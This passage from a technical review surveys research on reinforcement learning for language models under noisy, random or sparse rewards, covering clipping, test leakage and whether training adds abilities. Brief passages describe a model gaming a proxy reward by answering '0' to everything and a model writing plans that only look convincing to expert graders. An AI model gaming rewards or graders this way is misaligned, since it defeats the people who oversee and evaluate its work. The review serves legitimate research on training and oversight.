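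El Mansouri and colleagues found losses that varied far more. They trained five small models with Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They sampled five answers per question and made ten passes through the data. The table shows final accuracy in percent for some of their runs. MATH is the larger collection of competition problems that MATH-500 comes from.

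| Model and test | J | Correct rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

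The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. At the same J of 0.3, one model lost almost nothing and another lost more than half its accuracy, so J alone predicts the loss poorly. The Llama model that lost 0.2 points at J = 0.3 lost 1.8 under lighter noise, which suggests that chance differences between runs are at least that large.

Gupta and Joshi attribute losses of this size partly to their set-up, which had a fixed training budget, a penalty for moving away from the starting model and no clipping. The penalty makes the final success rate depend on J, but El Mansouri and colleagues' formula implies that the effect is tiny at the weight Gupta and Joshi used. With a J of 0.1 and a policy that starts out right 30% of the time, the final success rate would still exceed 99.9%. Sampling noise in a limited run is a more plausible cause, and the lack of clipping probably contributed too. In a shorter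 test of 50 updates on the smallest Llama model, ordinary clipping raised the scores under noise by six or seven points, but there was no noise-free run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of that gain was recovery from noise.

The correction in the last column replaces each reward r with

(r − false positive rate) / J

With a false positive rate of 0.3 and a false negative rate of 0.2, a rewarded answer gets 1.4 and an unrewarded one gets −0.6. Right answers then average 1 (0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6) and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Every corrected run in the table beat its uncorrected counterpart. But dividing by J enlarges the errors along with the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't change. That may be why the corrected runs at a J of 0.1 still finished 18 and 27 points below the clean ones. The method also assumes random errors. Gupta and Joshi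 report that a related correction failed on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

### What a policy can learn from one reward

Even perfect rewards carry little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares them with ordinary training on text, where every token (a word or piece of a word) provides information. In policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, the model learns from the advantage (how much better or worse an answer scored than expected), which supplies a roughly constant number of bits per answer, regardless of length. At one bit per answer, training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each supplies at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on 5.3 million answers, received at most 5.3 million bits.

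Thinking Machines tested whether a model needs many trainable parameters to learn so little information. The company froze Llama-3.1-8B's original parameters and trained an add-on with about 3 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the model's size. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole model. The result fits the low estimate, but it doesn't show how many of the available bits the policy used.

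One bit is also the most a verdict can carry. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, points out that a verdict teaches less the more predictable it is. If the policy succeeds half the time, a verdict carries up to one bit, and if it succeeds once in a hundred tries, up to 0.08 bits. An expert who gives 500 verdicts therefore conveys at most 500 bits. Those bits indicate which of the model's answers to prefer, and the content of the answers comes from the model.

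Optimists accept this arithmetic but deny that it matters much. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, observes that reward training often brings large gains within ten updates. It argues that although rewards carry few bits, all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to it. As support, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reward training, even though imitation supplies information at every token. On this view, a few bits are enough when the policy developers want is close to the one they have.

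If that is right, noise tolerance is indirect evidence that few labels can be enough. Lv and colleagues' policy reached 72% on at most about 560 bits of information about which side was right. By the 1/J² rule, its 19,200 noisy questions were equivalent to about 770 clean ones, or some 3,100 correctly judged answers. The most natural explanation for learning from so weak a signal is that there was little to learn, in which case a few hundred well-judged questions might have worked nearly as well. They would fill only six batches of 128, so the developer would have to repeat them many times or take larger steps. A method from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) gives some further support by compressing the changes RLVR makes to a model into a few kilobytes. That is tens of thousands of bits, but it is an upper limit on the size of the change, much of which may not have to come from the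 labels.

The estimate of 770 questions applies to one model and to mathematics it had largely mastered in pretraining. A hard task may require a bigger change to the model, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* concedes that rewards cannot produce a change that takes a great many bits, such as learning a language from scratch. Developers deal with this through mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the target behaviour until it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards. For research plans or security reviews, the people who write or select that text may have to be the same experts whose time the developer hoped to save.

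## Why random and wrong rewards raised test scores

In 2025, researchers reported that a widely used open model improved greatly when a coin flip decided its rewards, although a reward that carries no information should teach a model nothing. Other groups have since offered several explanations, most of which weaken what would otherwise be the strongest evidence that reward training needs little expert judgment.

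### Coin flips and wrong labels

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and 16 rollouts per question. They replaced the usual reward with weaker ones. One rewarded the model for matching wrong labels. To make these labels, they took the model's most common answer to each question before this training and kept only the questions on which that answer was wrong. Another, the format reward, only required the model to put any final answer in a box.

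The untrained model solved 49.4% of MATH-500. The table shows how much it gained from 300 updates with each reward.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer, right or wrong | +27.1 |
| A wrong label | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | +13.8 |

The figures for correct answers and coin flips are from the current version, revised in February 2026. The other three are from the original version of June 2025.

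Shao and colleagues tried the same rewards on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse when the reward had nothing to do with correctness.

Wrong and random rewards also helped less on a newer test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American math competition, wrong labels and coin flips each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear lead, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

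### How a coin flip can move a model

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so under random rewards the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Random rewards therefore don't help by rewarding mostly right answers, since most of the answers they penalize would be right as well.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and for each token it tracks

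ratio = probability now / probability when the policy wrote the answer

Clipping removes the upward push from a positive advantage once the ratio of a token's new probability to its earlier one passes 1.2, and the downward push from a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. Random rewards push up as often as down between these limits, but outside them only pushes back toward the earlier probability remain, so clipping tends to return the token to that probability.

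Clipping pulls unlikely tokens down more than likely ones. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to pass the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping never pulls it down. A token with a probability of 0.02 passes the limit at 0.024, a rise of only 0.004. Over many batches, likely tokens can keep the gains they made by chance while unlikely ones tend to lose theirs, so the policy does more of what it already tended to do.

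Whether that helps depends on the model's habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output, since it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. If accuracy with and without code stayed the same, that increase would add roughly 10 points to the score, about half of the observed gain. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but reinforcing that habit was very unlikely to help, because the model was right in only 21% of those answers and in 40% of the rest.

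Changing the habit directly had similar effects. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. But code can't be the only cause, because wrong labels raised the MATH-500 score just as much when answers containing Python got no reward. The format reward stopped raising scores under that restriction. With correct rewards, the model first used more code and later less, as its reasoning in words improved.

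### Disagreement about clipping

If clipping is the cause, random rewards should have no effect without it. Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways and no longer saw a reliable gain, although some unclipped runs still reached high scores. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also attribute the effect to the algorithm. They trained the same kind of model on random rewards with two methods that estimate the direction of improvement without clipping, and its performance stayed flat. With GRPO, its performance rose in one run and fell in another that differed only in its random seed. GRPO also showed the bias in a toy problem with two equally good choices, drifting toward the one the policy had favoured at the start.

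Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculate that, at typical settings, the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because the ordinary updates average out to zero under random rewards, and a much smaller correction could still have a larger overall effect if it always favoured likely tokens. The gains without clipping are better evidence, but Shao and colleagues and Oertell and colleagues both saw results vary widely from run to run, so a handful of runs can easily mislead.

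Chen and colleagues put more weight on the strength of the model. They measured entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many answers and low when it concentrates on a few. Clipping lowered entropy and removing clipping raised it, yet scores could improve in both cases. When entropy falls, the effect depends on which answer was already most likely. A policy that gives the right answer 60% of the time improves by concentrating on its most likely answer. The same change makes a policy worse if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time.

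Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder, its score fluctuated with little improvement. Two stronger models made early gains on the same problems. One, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs, also rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 updates without clipping, before its training broke down at around update 150. So random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family if it already reasons well.

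The paper's mathematical explanation is less convincing. It relies on the sum of how far each correct answer's reward lies above the group average. In a group of 16 answers, random rewards typically move this sum by about 1.0 in either direction when eight answers are correct, and by about 0.66 when 14 are. This explains why training is smoother for strong models, but not why their scores would rise, because the average movement is zero in both cases.

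### Leaked test questions

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, a 2025 version of LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

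Leaked questions and clipping can work together, because the model already assigns a high probability to answers it has memorized. But if the model had memorized so many answers, its initial score of 49.4% is surprisingly low. Wu and colleagues found that the prompt was partly responsible. The standard chat template wraps each question in text that the base model had never trained on, and the model's accuracy was much higher without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to that higher level. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's group reported that replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training which supposedly improves reasoning should at least beat methods that need no training, such as adding worked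 examples to the prompt.

Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions at random to create a test that no model could have memorized. They trained on 700 five-step expressions and, separately, 700 ten-step expressions, with partial credit for answers close to the true value. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it made before this training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain, and with inverted rewards, the model collapsed.

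Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, rather than mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. However, their arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in difficulty as well as leakage, because ten-step calculations are hard for this model. According to Chen and colleagues, random rewards should fail on hard problems whether or not the problems have leaked. Training with random rewards on new problems that the model finds easy would separate the two explanations. Recall of stored answers can't be the whole explanation, since Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when the numbers in benchmark questions changed.

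Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the network. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with uninformative or wrong rewards. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. After the training, the answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to the model, while the text of the questions became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo2, both became less predictable.

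Restoring part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before training lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%. The untrained model reached 78% on these questions in the same test, so the change removed 12 of the 20 points gained. Accuracy on LiveMathBench questions stayed at 70%.

In a more selective test, Yan and colleagues used a detector to flag questions that seemed to trigger recall, and they weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 for those questions only. Of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly solved, 19 became wrong again, so these neurons can account for only a minority of the gains. Yan and colleagues also count any question that the model learned to answer as leaked, even if the improvement came from better formatting. MinervaMath, one of the two test sets that they treat as contaminated, may hardly have leaked. In Wu and colleagues' test, the model could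 complete only 0.37% of its problems when given the first 60% of each one.

### Wrong labels that were right

Wrong labels need a different explanation from random rewards because they consistently favour a particular answer. Shao and colleagues suggested that many of these labels were close to the truth, so they rewarded reasoning that was mostly sound. Zhu and Kang found that many of the supposedly wrong labels were correct.

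Zhu and Kang first examined 20 of the labels by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognize the right answer in a different notation. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with these lists, and had GPT-5 review the labels that still looked wrong. They found no mistakes in its decisions in a final sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the data.

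When trained on the remaining labels, which were all wrong, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct labels. It scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than with a format reward, which suggests that it learned little from the wrong labels beyond how to present an answer. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The wrong labels were the model's own common mistakes, so it could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels.

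In the original experiment, the model trained on wrong labels scored only 5 points lower on MATH-500 than the one trained on correct labels. Some of the supposedly wrong labels were in fact correct, which probably explains part of the difference from Zhu and Kang's result. But Zhu and Kang also used a learning rate ten times as high, so it is unclear how large that part is.

Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. The drop in test scores grew from 1.5 points when 10% of labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. They conclude that no level of noise is safe, though one could fairly accept a 1.5-point drop in exchange for much cheaper labels. With half the labels wrong, none of five modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

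Random reference answers did far more damage. Zhu and Kang assigned each problem an arbitrary answer, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and rewarded the model for matching it. Even though they stopped training early, the model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than it had before training.

This doesn't contradict the gains from random rewards. A coin flip has a J of zero and its result changes every time, whereas an arbitrary key stays the same and almost never rewards a right answer, so its J is slightly negative. Most groups of 16 answers contain no match with the key and provide no signal. When one answer matches, GRPO gives it an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, because it is the only success in its group. Training therefore mostly reinforces wrong answers that happen to match the key, which probably explains why the model got worse.

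### Annotators' mistakes in database queries

All of these experiments used artificial errors. Zhu and Kang also studied real errors in Text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-English question into a database query. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or a hand-corrected version of 600 examples. More than half of the original examples contained mistakes. They tested the models on a separate set that others had already corrected.

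The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on clean data. A method that adjusts rewards for known error rates didn't consistently help, and models trained with it still scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than the clean-data models. The annotators' mistakes weren't the random errors that such methods assume.

This experiment resembles sparse expert oversight more than the others with wrong rewards do, because it used large models and a small number of labels written by people. The models still learned something from the original labels, but careful review of just 600 examples made a substantial difference. This suggests that when labels are scarce, some of the experts' time is better spent checking labels than producing more. The comparison doesn't show how many correct labels would have been enough, because both sets were the same size.

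### What the gains imply for expert labels

The coin-flip result supports the idea that reward training can draw out existing abilities with very little information. It goes further than the argument for using few experts requires, because the rewards contained no information about right answers. But if a developer can gain 15 to 20 points by changing the prompt, experts aren't needed for that part of the improvement, though they matter for the part that depends on knowing which answers are right.

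On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the model's score by 29.1 points and random rewards raised it by 21.4, so 7.7 points of the gain depended on the rewards being correct. Suppose a noisy judge raised the same model's score by 25 points. This would be 86% of the gain from correct rewards, but it would include only 3.6 of the 7.7 points that depend on correctness, which is less than half. An experiment on this model can therefore make training look much more tolerant of errors than it is.

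Results with very few labels have the same problem. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 26.0 points by training it on a single question with a correct answer. But rewarding answers by coin flip raised the score almost as much, and the single question seldom helped models from other families, so the result is weak evidence that one expert label is enough. Rahman and colleagues' gain of about 30 points from eight questions, on a smaller Qwen mathematics model, calls for similar caution, because the sentence about Python by itself raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by 24.2 points.

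The main experiments on noise tolerance are more reliable because they included judges no better than a coin flip. With those judges, the policies of Lv, Plesner and Rad and their colleagues all did far worse than with correct rewards. Their policies had clearly been learning from the correct part of the noisy rewards, so the coin-flip result on Qwen2.5-Math-7B doesn't explain their noise tolerance. That result also can't show that hard tasks need few labels, since a model may have no good habit on such a task for random rewards to strengthen.

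Developers can test for this. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends trying new training methods on several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards for comparison. For a task that only experts can judge, these comparison runs need no expert labels during training, so experts would only have to grade the answers to the final test.

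## Whether reward training adds ability or draws out what is there

The argument for sparse oversight depends on the assumptions that rewards mainly elicit abilities a model already has and that capable models have the abilities hard tasks require. If so, expert feedback needs to provide little information. Suppose a model has sixteen ways of approaching a type of problem, and only one works. Identifying it takes log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of information. A judge who errs on 40% of verdicts supplies at most 0.029 bits per verdict, so about 140 verdicts could in principle be enough.

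Now suppose the model would write a correct solution only once in a billion attempts. Singling out that solution takes only about 30 bits, but a judge can't score an answer until the model writes it, so the model might need a billion attempts to earn one reward. The amount of feedback a task needs therefore depends heavily on whether training has to select a habit the model already has or build a new one.

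### Solving the same problems more reliably

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR as currently practised only draws out abilities the starting model already has. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

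In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

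On new problems, single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. Most of the later improvement was only on the training problems.

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once before reward training, including all 19 that a version trained with rewards solved. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the starting model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school math problems it had answered correctly. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound.

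By contrast, training on a stronger model's worked solutions raised the share of problems the smaller model solved, however many attempts it was allowed. This suggests that the solutions contained methods it had lacked.

### What pass@k can prove

A model that succeeds on 0.5% of its attempts at a problem has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises its success rate to 50%, pass@256 rises only from 72% to 100%, although the model is now a hundred times as likely to succeed on any one attempt. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined.

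A high pass@k for the starting model shows that it could already produce correct answers, provided it wasn't guessing. A low pass@k doesn't show that it couldn't, because a model with a success rate of one in 10,000 has only a 2.5% chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts.

Easy tests also leave little room for new ability to appear. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96.2% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts. That objection doesn't apply to the competition problems in the table, because the starting model failed on almost a third of them. But Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would change the result.

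### Skills the starting model lacked

A better test of whether training can add ability uses a task that the starting model almost never solves and cannot have seen before. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such a task from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tapes they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average success rate is almost certainly below 0.03%.

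Ordinary GRPO made no progress because no program passed all its tests. So Sun and colleagues first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only complete success. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates after the switch, then climbed abruptly. The trained model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

This is strong evidence that reward training can add an ability, but it took a lot of feedback. Each update used 768 programs, so the tests scored about 346,000 programs during the long plateau alone. When fewer than 1% of answers succeed, each verdict carries at most 0.08 bits, so these verdicts supplied at most about 28,000 bits. Lv and colleagues' policy reached 72% on MATH-500 with at most about 560 bits about which answers were right. Both policies may have used much less information than these limits. Still, the new skill took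 far more verdicts than Lv and colleagues' policy needed, and they came from tests rather than a noisy judge.

More detailed feedback can also partly make up for a model's lack of successes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters initially produced the desired behaviour about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only complete success did not work, but giving partial credit raised the rate to nearly 50%. Unit tests supply partial credit without taking an expert's time, whereas an expert who has to grade each step of a research plan would spend longer on every output.

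Models can also build new skills by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model individual functions that transform strings of text. They then rewarded it for predicting the result of applying two functions in a row. The model learned to handle pairs it had never seen and chains longer than any in its reward training. It could also combine skills in a different task if it had already learned that task's basic skills. Training the model to imitate solutions from the same data didn't have these effects, and neither did rewarding it on single functions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that other studies found no new skills because they tested models on tasks the models could already do well.

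Further studies support part of this account. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), when a model had first learned the component skills, the version with reward training outperformed the version without it, even when both had many attempts. When the model had instead memorized the combined task, the version without reward training caught up within 32 attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to produce solutions with structures they had not encountered in training.

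*Composition-RL* (2026) reports large gains on more ordinary problems. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on problems with two linked parts reached 69.4% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on single problems. But these figures are averages over individual attempts, so the model could be solving problems more reliably that it could already solve sometimes, rather than solving new ones.

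Other results show limits to this kind of learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reward training but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models to build a simple data structure, and the training transferred only weakly to a version that needed one additional operation. Reward training can therefore combine known skills into new ones, at least when it includes practice at combining them, but there is much less evidence that it can teach a component skill the model lacks.

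Demonstrations may supply missing skills more efficiently. When every attempt fails, reward training has nothing to reinforce (*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025). In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then continued with GRPO. They did this three times, using about 60 solutions per model. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

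Experts could plausibly write 60 solutions. But to find suitable problems, Cai and colleagues checked up to 768 attempts at each candidate problem in every round, and the reward training also needed an answer key. Their method therefore needs few demonstrations but a very large number of checks that each take little effort.

### How prior knowledge affects weak supervision

Rahman and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model that knows more needs less feedback. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, which they chose because pretraining covers mathematics heavily, science moderately and graph puzzles hardly at all. A standard run lasted 496 updates, with 64 questions per update and eight answers per question.

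They varied the number of questions from 8 to 2,048 and measured when training saturated (when the average reward first reached 99% of its maximum). The table shows the results with eight questions.

| Subject and test | Model | Updates before saturation | Gain by then, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 55 | 10.8 |
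| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | 1.8 |
| Graph puzzles, Largest Island | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 19.8 |
| Graph puzzles, Largest Island | Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 1.8 |

The Llama models quickly mastered the eight questions they trained on, but less of what they learned carried over to other questions. They needed at least 512 training questions to improve substantially. For Qwen, the number of training questions hardly mattered in mathematics, and it made little difference in science until training saturated.

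On a second graph puzzle, however, the Llama model gained slightly more than the Qwen model. The researchers also started from Llama models that had instruction training and Qwen models that did not, so some of Qwen's larger gains elsewhere may have come from learning to present answers properly.

To test the effect of noise, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct labels on a fraction of 2,048 questions with wrong ones. They chose each wrong label by sampling 96 answers from the model and taking its most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science at up to 70%. Llama got worse on those subjects at 50% and above, as did Qwen on graph puzzles.

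These errors were more persistent than the ones Lv and colleagues introduced. Training repeated each question about 15 times with the same wrong label, so Qwen's tolerance can't come from different errors on the same question cancelling out. Some of the supposedly wrong labels may have been right, a flaw that Zhu and Kang found in similar data.

However, 70% corruption is milder than it sounds. Inverting a question's rewards pays for every wrong answer, while a wrong label pays only for the answers that match it. Let m be the share of wrong answers that match the label. If the policy does equally well on corrupted and clean questions, right answers earn 0.3 on average and wrong ones 0.7 × m, so

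J = 0.3 − 0.7m

This is positive as long as m is below 0.43. A model that makes varied mistakes can therefore still learn from mostly wrong labels. At 50% corruption, J is 0.5 × (1 − m), which is positive unless all wrong answers are identical. Llama got worse anyway, so the sign of J doesn't explain its failure. In mathematics, its training reward rose almost equally fast at every level of corruption, which suggests it was memorizing whatever labels it received.

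The third test replaced correct labels with two proxy rewards, one for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers and one for confidence. Since neither reward uses outside information, they can only strengthen what the model already tends to do. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept its improvement under majority voting, and confidence rewards eventually ruined every model. A larger Qwen model trained on science questions learned to answer "0" to everything, which guaranteed agreement. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then gave 0 as its final answer.

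### Reasoning that supports the answer

Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's answers in mathematics varied more than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't seem to explain why the Llama models failed there. But Llama's reasoning often didn't support the answer it gave. The researchers call reasoning faithful when it logically leads to the final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They had OpenAI's o3 rate faithfulness in small samples of answers during training. In every subject, the model with the widest variety of faithful reasoning generalized best.

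They compared four versions of Llama-3.2-3B to see which part of its extra preparation had made weak supervision work. Two received further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. All four then learned from solutions to the same 43,500 problems, which included either the full reasoning or only the final write-up. The table shows how each version then performed in reward training on mathematics.

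| Preparation | Eight questions | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-ups only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Full reasoning | Modest gain | Modest gain | No gain |
| Mathematical text and write-ups | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Modest gain |
| Mathematical text and full reasoning | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Preparing the model with full reasoning also made its own reasoning more faithful and delayed saturation. This supports the idea that faithfulness matters, but the preparation could have improved the model in other ways.

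A well-prepared model can learn from eight questions, but its preparation included 43,500 worked solutions that someone had already checked for correct final answers. As with mid-training, experts might have to supply such solutions for tasks that only they can judge.

### Telling a model which ability to use

Even if the most capable models already have the abilities that hard tasks need, and oversight only has to elicit them, elicitation can require many correct verdicts. Yue and colleagues' policy had received about 461,000 by the end of its 450 updates, but it still solved only 28% of new problems on the first attempt. The starting model could solve 69% of them within 256 attempts. All six reinforcement learning algorithms they tried left a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the trained model's success rate in one attempt and the starting model's in 256.

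In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show what reward training must still teach a model that already has every ability it needs. They invented an arithmetic task in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In half the problems, the model applies a series of operations to a known number. In the other half, it sees the result and has to find the starting number. Working forward suits the first kind and working backward the second.

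The researchers used worked solutions to short problems to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B one or both methods. They then trained it with correct rewards on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows its accuracy on these longer problems.

| Methods taught | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0% | 95.7% |

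The model that had learned both methods at first chose between them at random. Within about 40 updates, it learned which method to use for each kind of problem, and this accounted for most of its improvement. Its skill at carrying out the methods improved more slowly. The models that knew only one method never discovered the other.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that reward training didn't teach their model to link several problems unless it had already seen two-part examples. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that two models with similar test scores may differ in how much they can gain from further training, which could help explain such conflicts.

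In theory, elicitation can require very little information. Choosing between two methods for each of two kinds of problem takes only two binary choices, or two bits. In practice, 40 updates used at least 1,280 scored answers, and eight times as many if the stated batch size counts questions rather than answers. Selection was fast by the standards of reward training, but it still took hundreds of times as many verdicts as the theoretical minimum.

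The verdicts also have to distinguish the ability the expert wants from the others the model has. A capable model may be able to write research plans that would work and also plans that merely look convincing. Suppose an expert would give both kinds of plan the same verdict on 95% of tasks. Only about 25 of 500 random spot-checks would then help the model learn which kind to write. If the expert erred at random on a fifth of those 25, the verdicts would provide at most 7 bits of information about which kind the expert wants. The same number of judgments could provide far more if experts concentrated on tasks where the two kinds of plan lead to different results, but they would first have to know which tasks those are.

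## What reward noise does when the model rarely succeeds

Most experiments on noise tolerance use tasks that the model already solves fairly often. When the model rarely succeeds, a judge with the same error rates does more harm, because it grades far more wrong answers that it could accept by mistake.

### How rare success multiplies false positives

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If the policy's success rate is s, the share of rewarded answers that are right is

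0.9s / (0.9s + 0.1(1 − s))

Out of 1,000 answers at a 50% success rate, the judge rewards 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. At a 1% success rate, it rewards 9 right answers and 99 wrong ones.

| Success rate | Rewarded answers that are right | Groups of 16 with at least one right answer | Noisy verdicts needed to match one perfect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 50% | 81% | 2.6 |
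| 1% | 8% | 15% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 140 |

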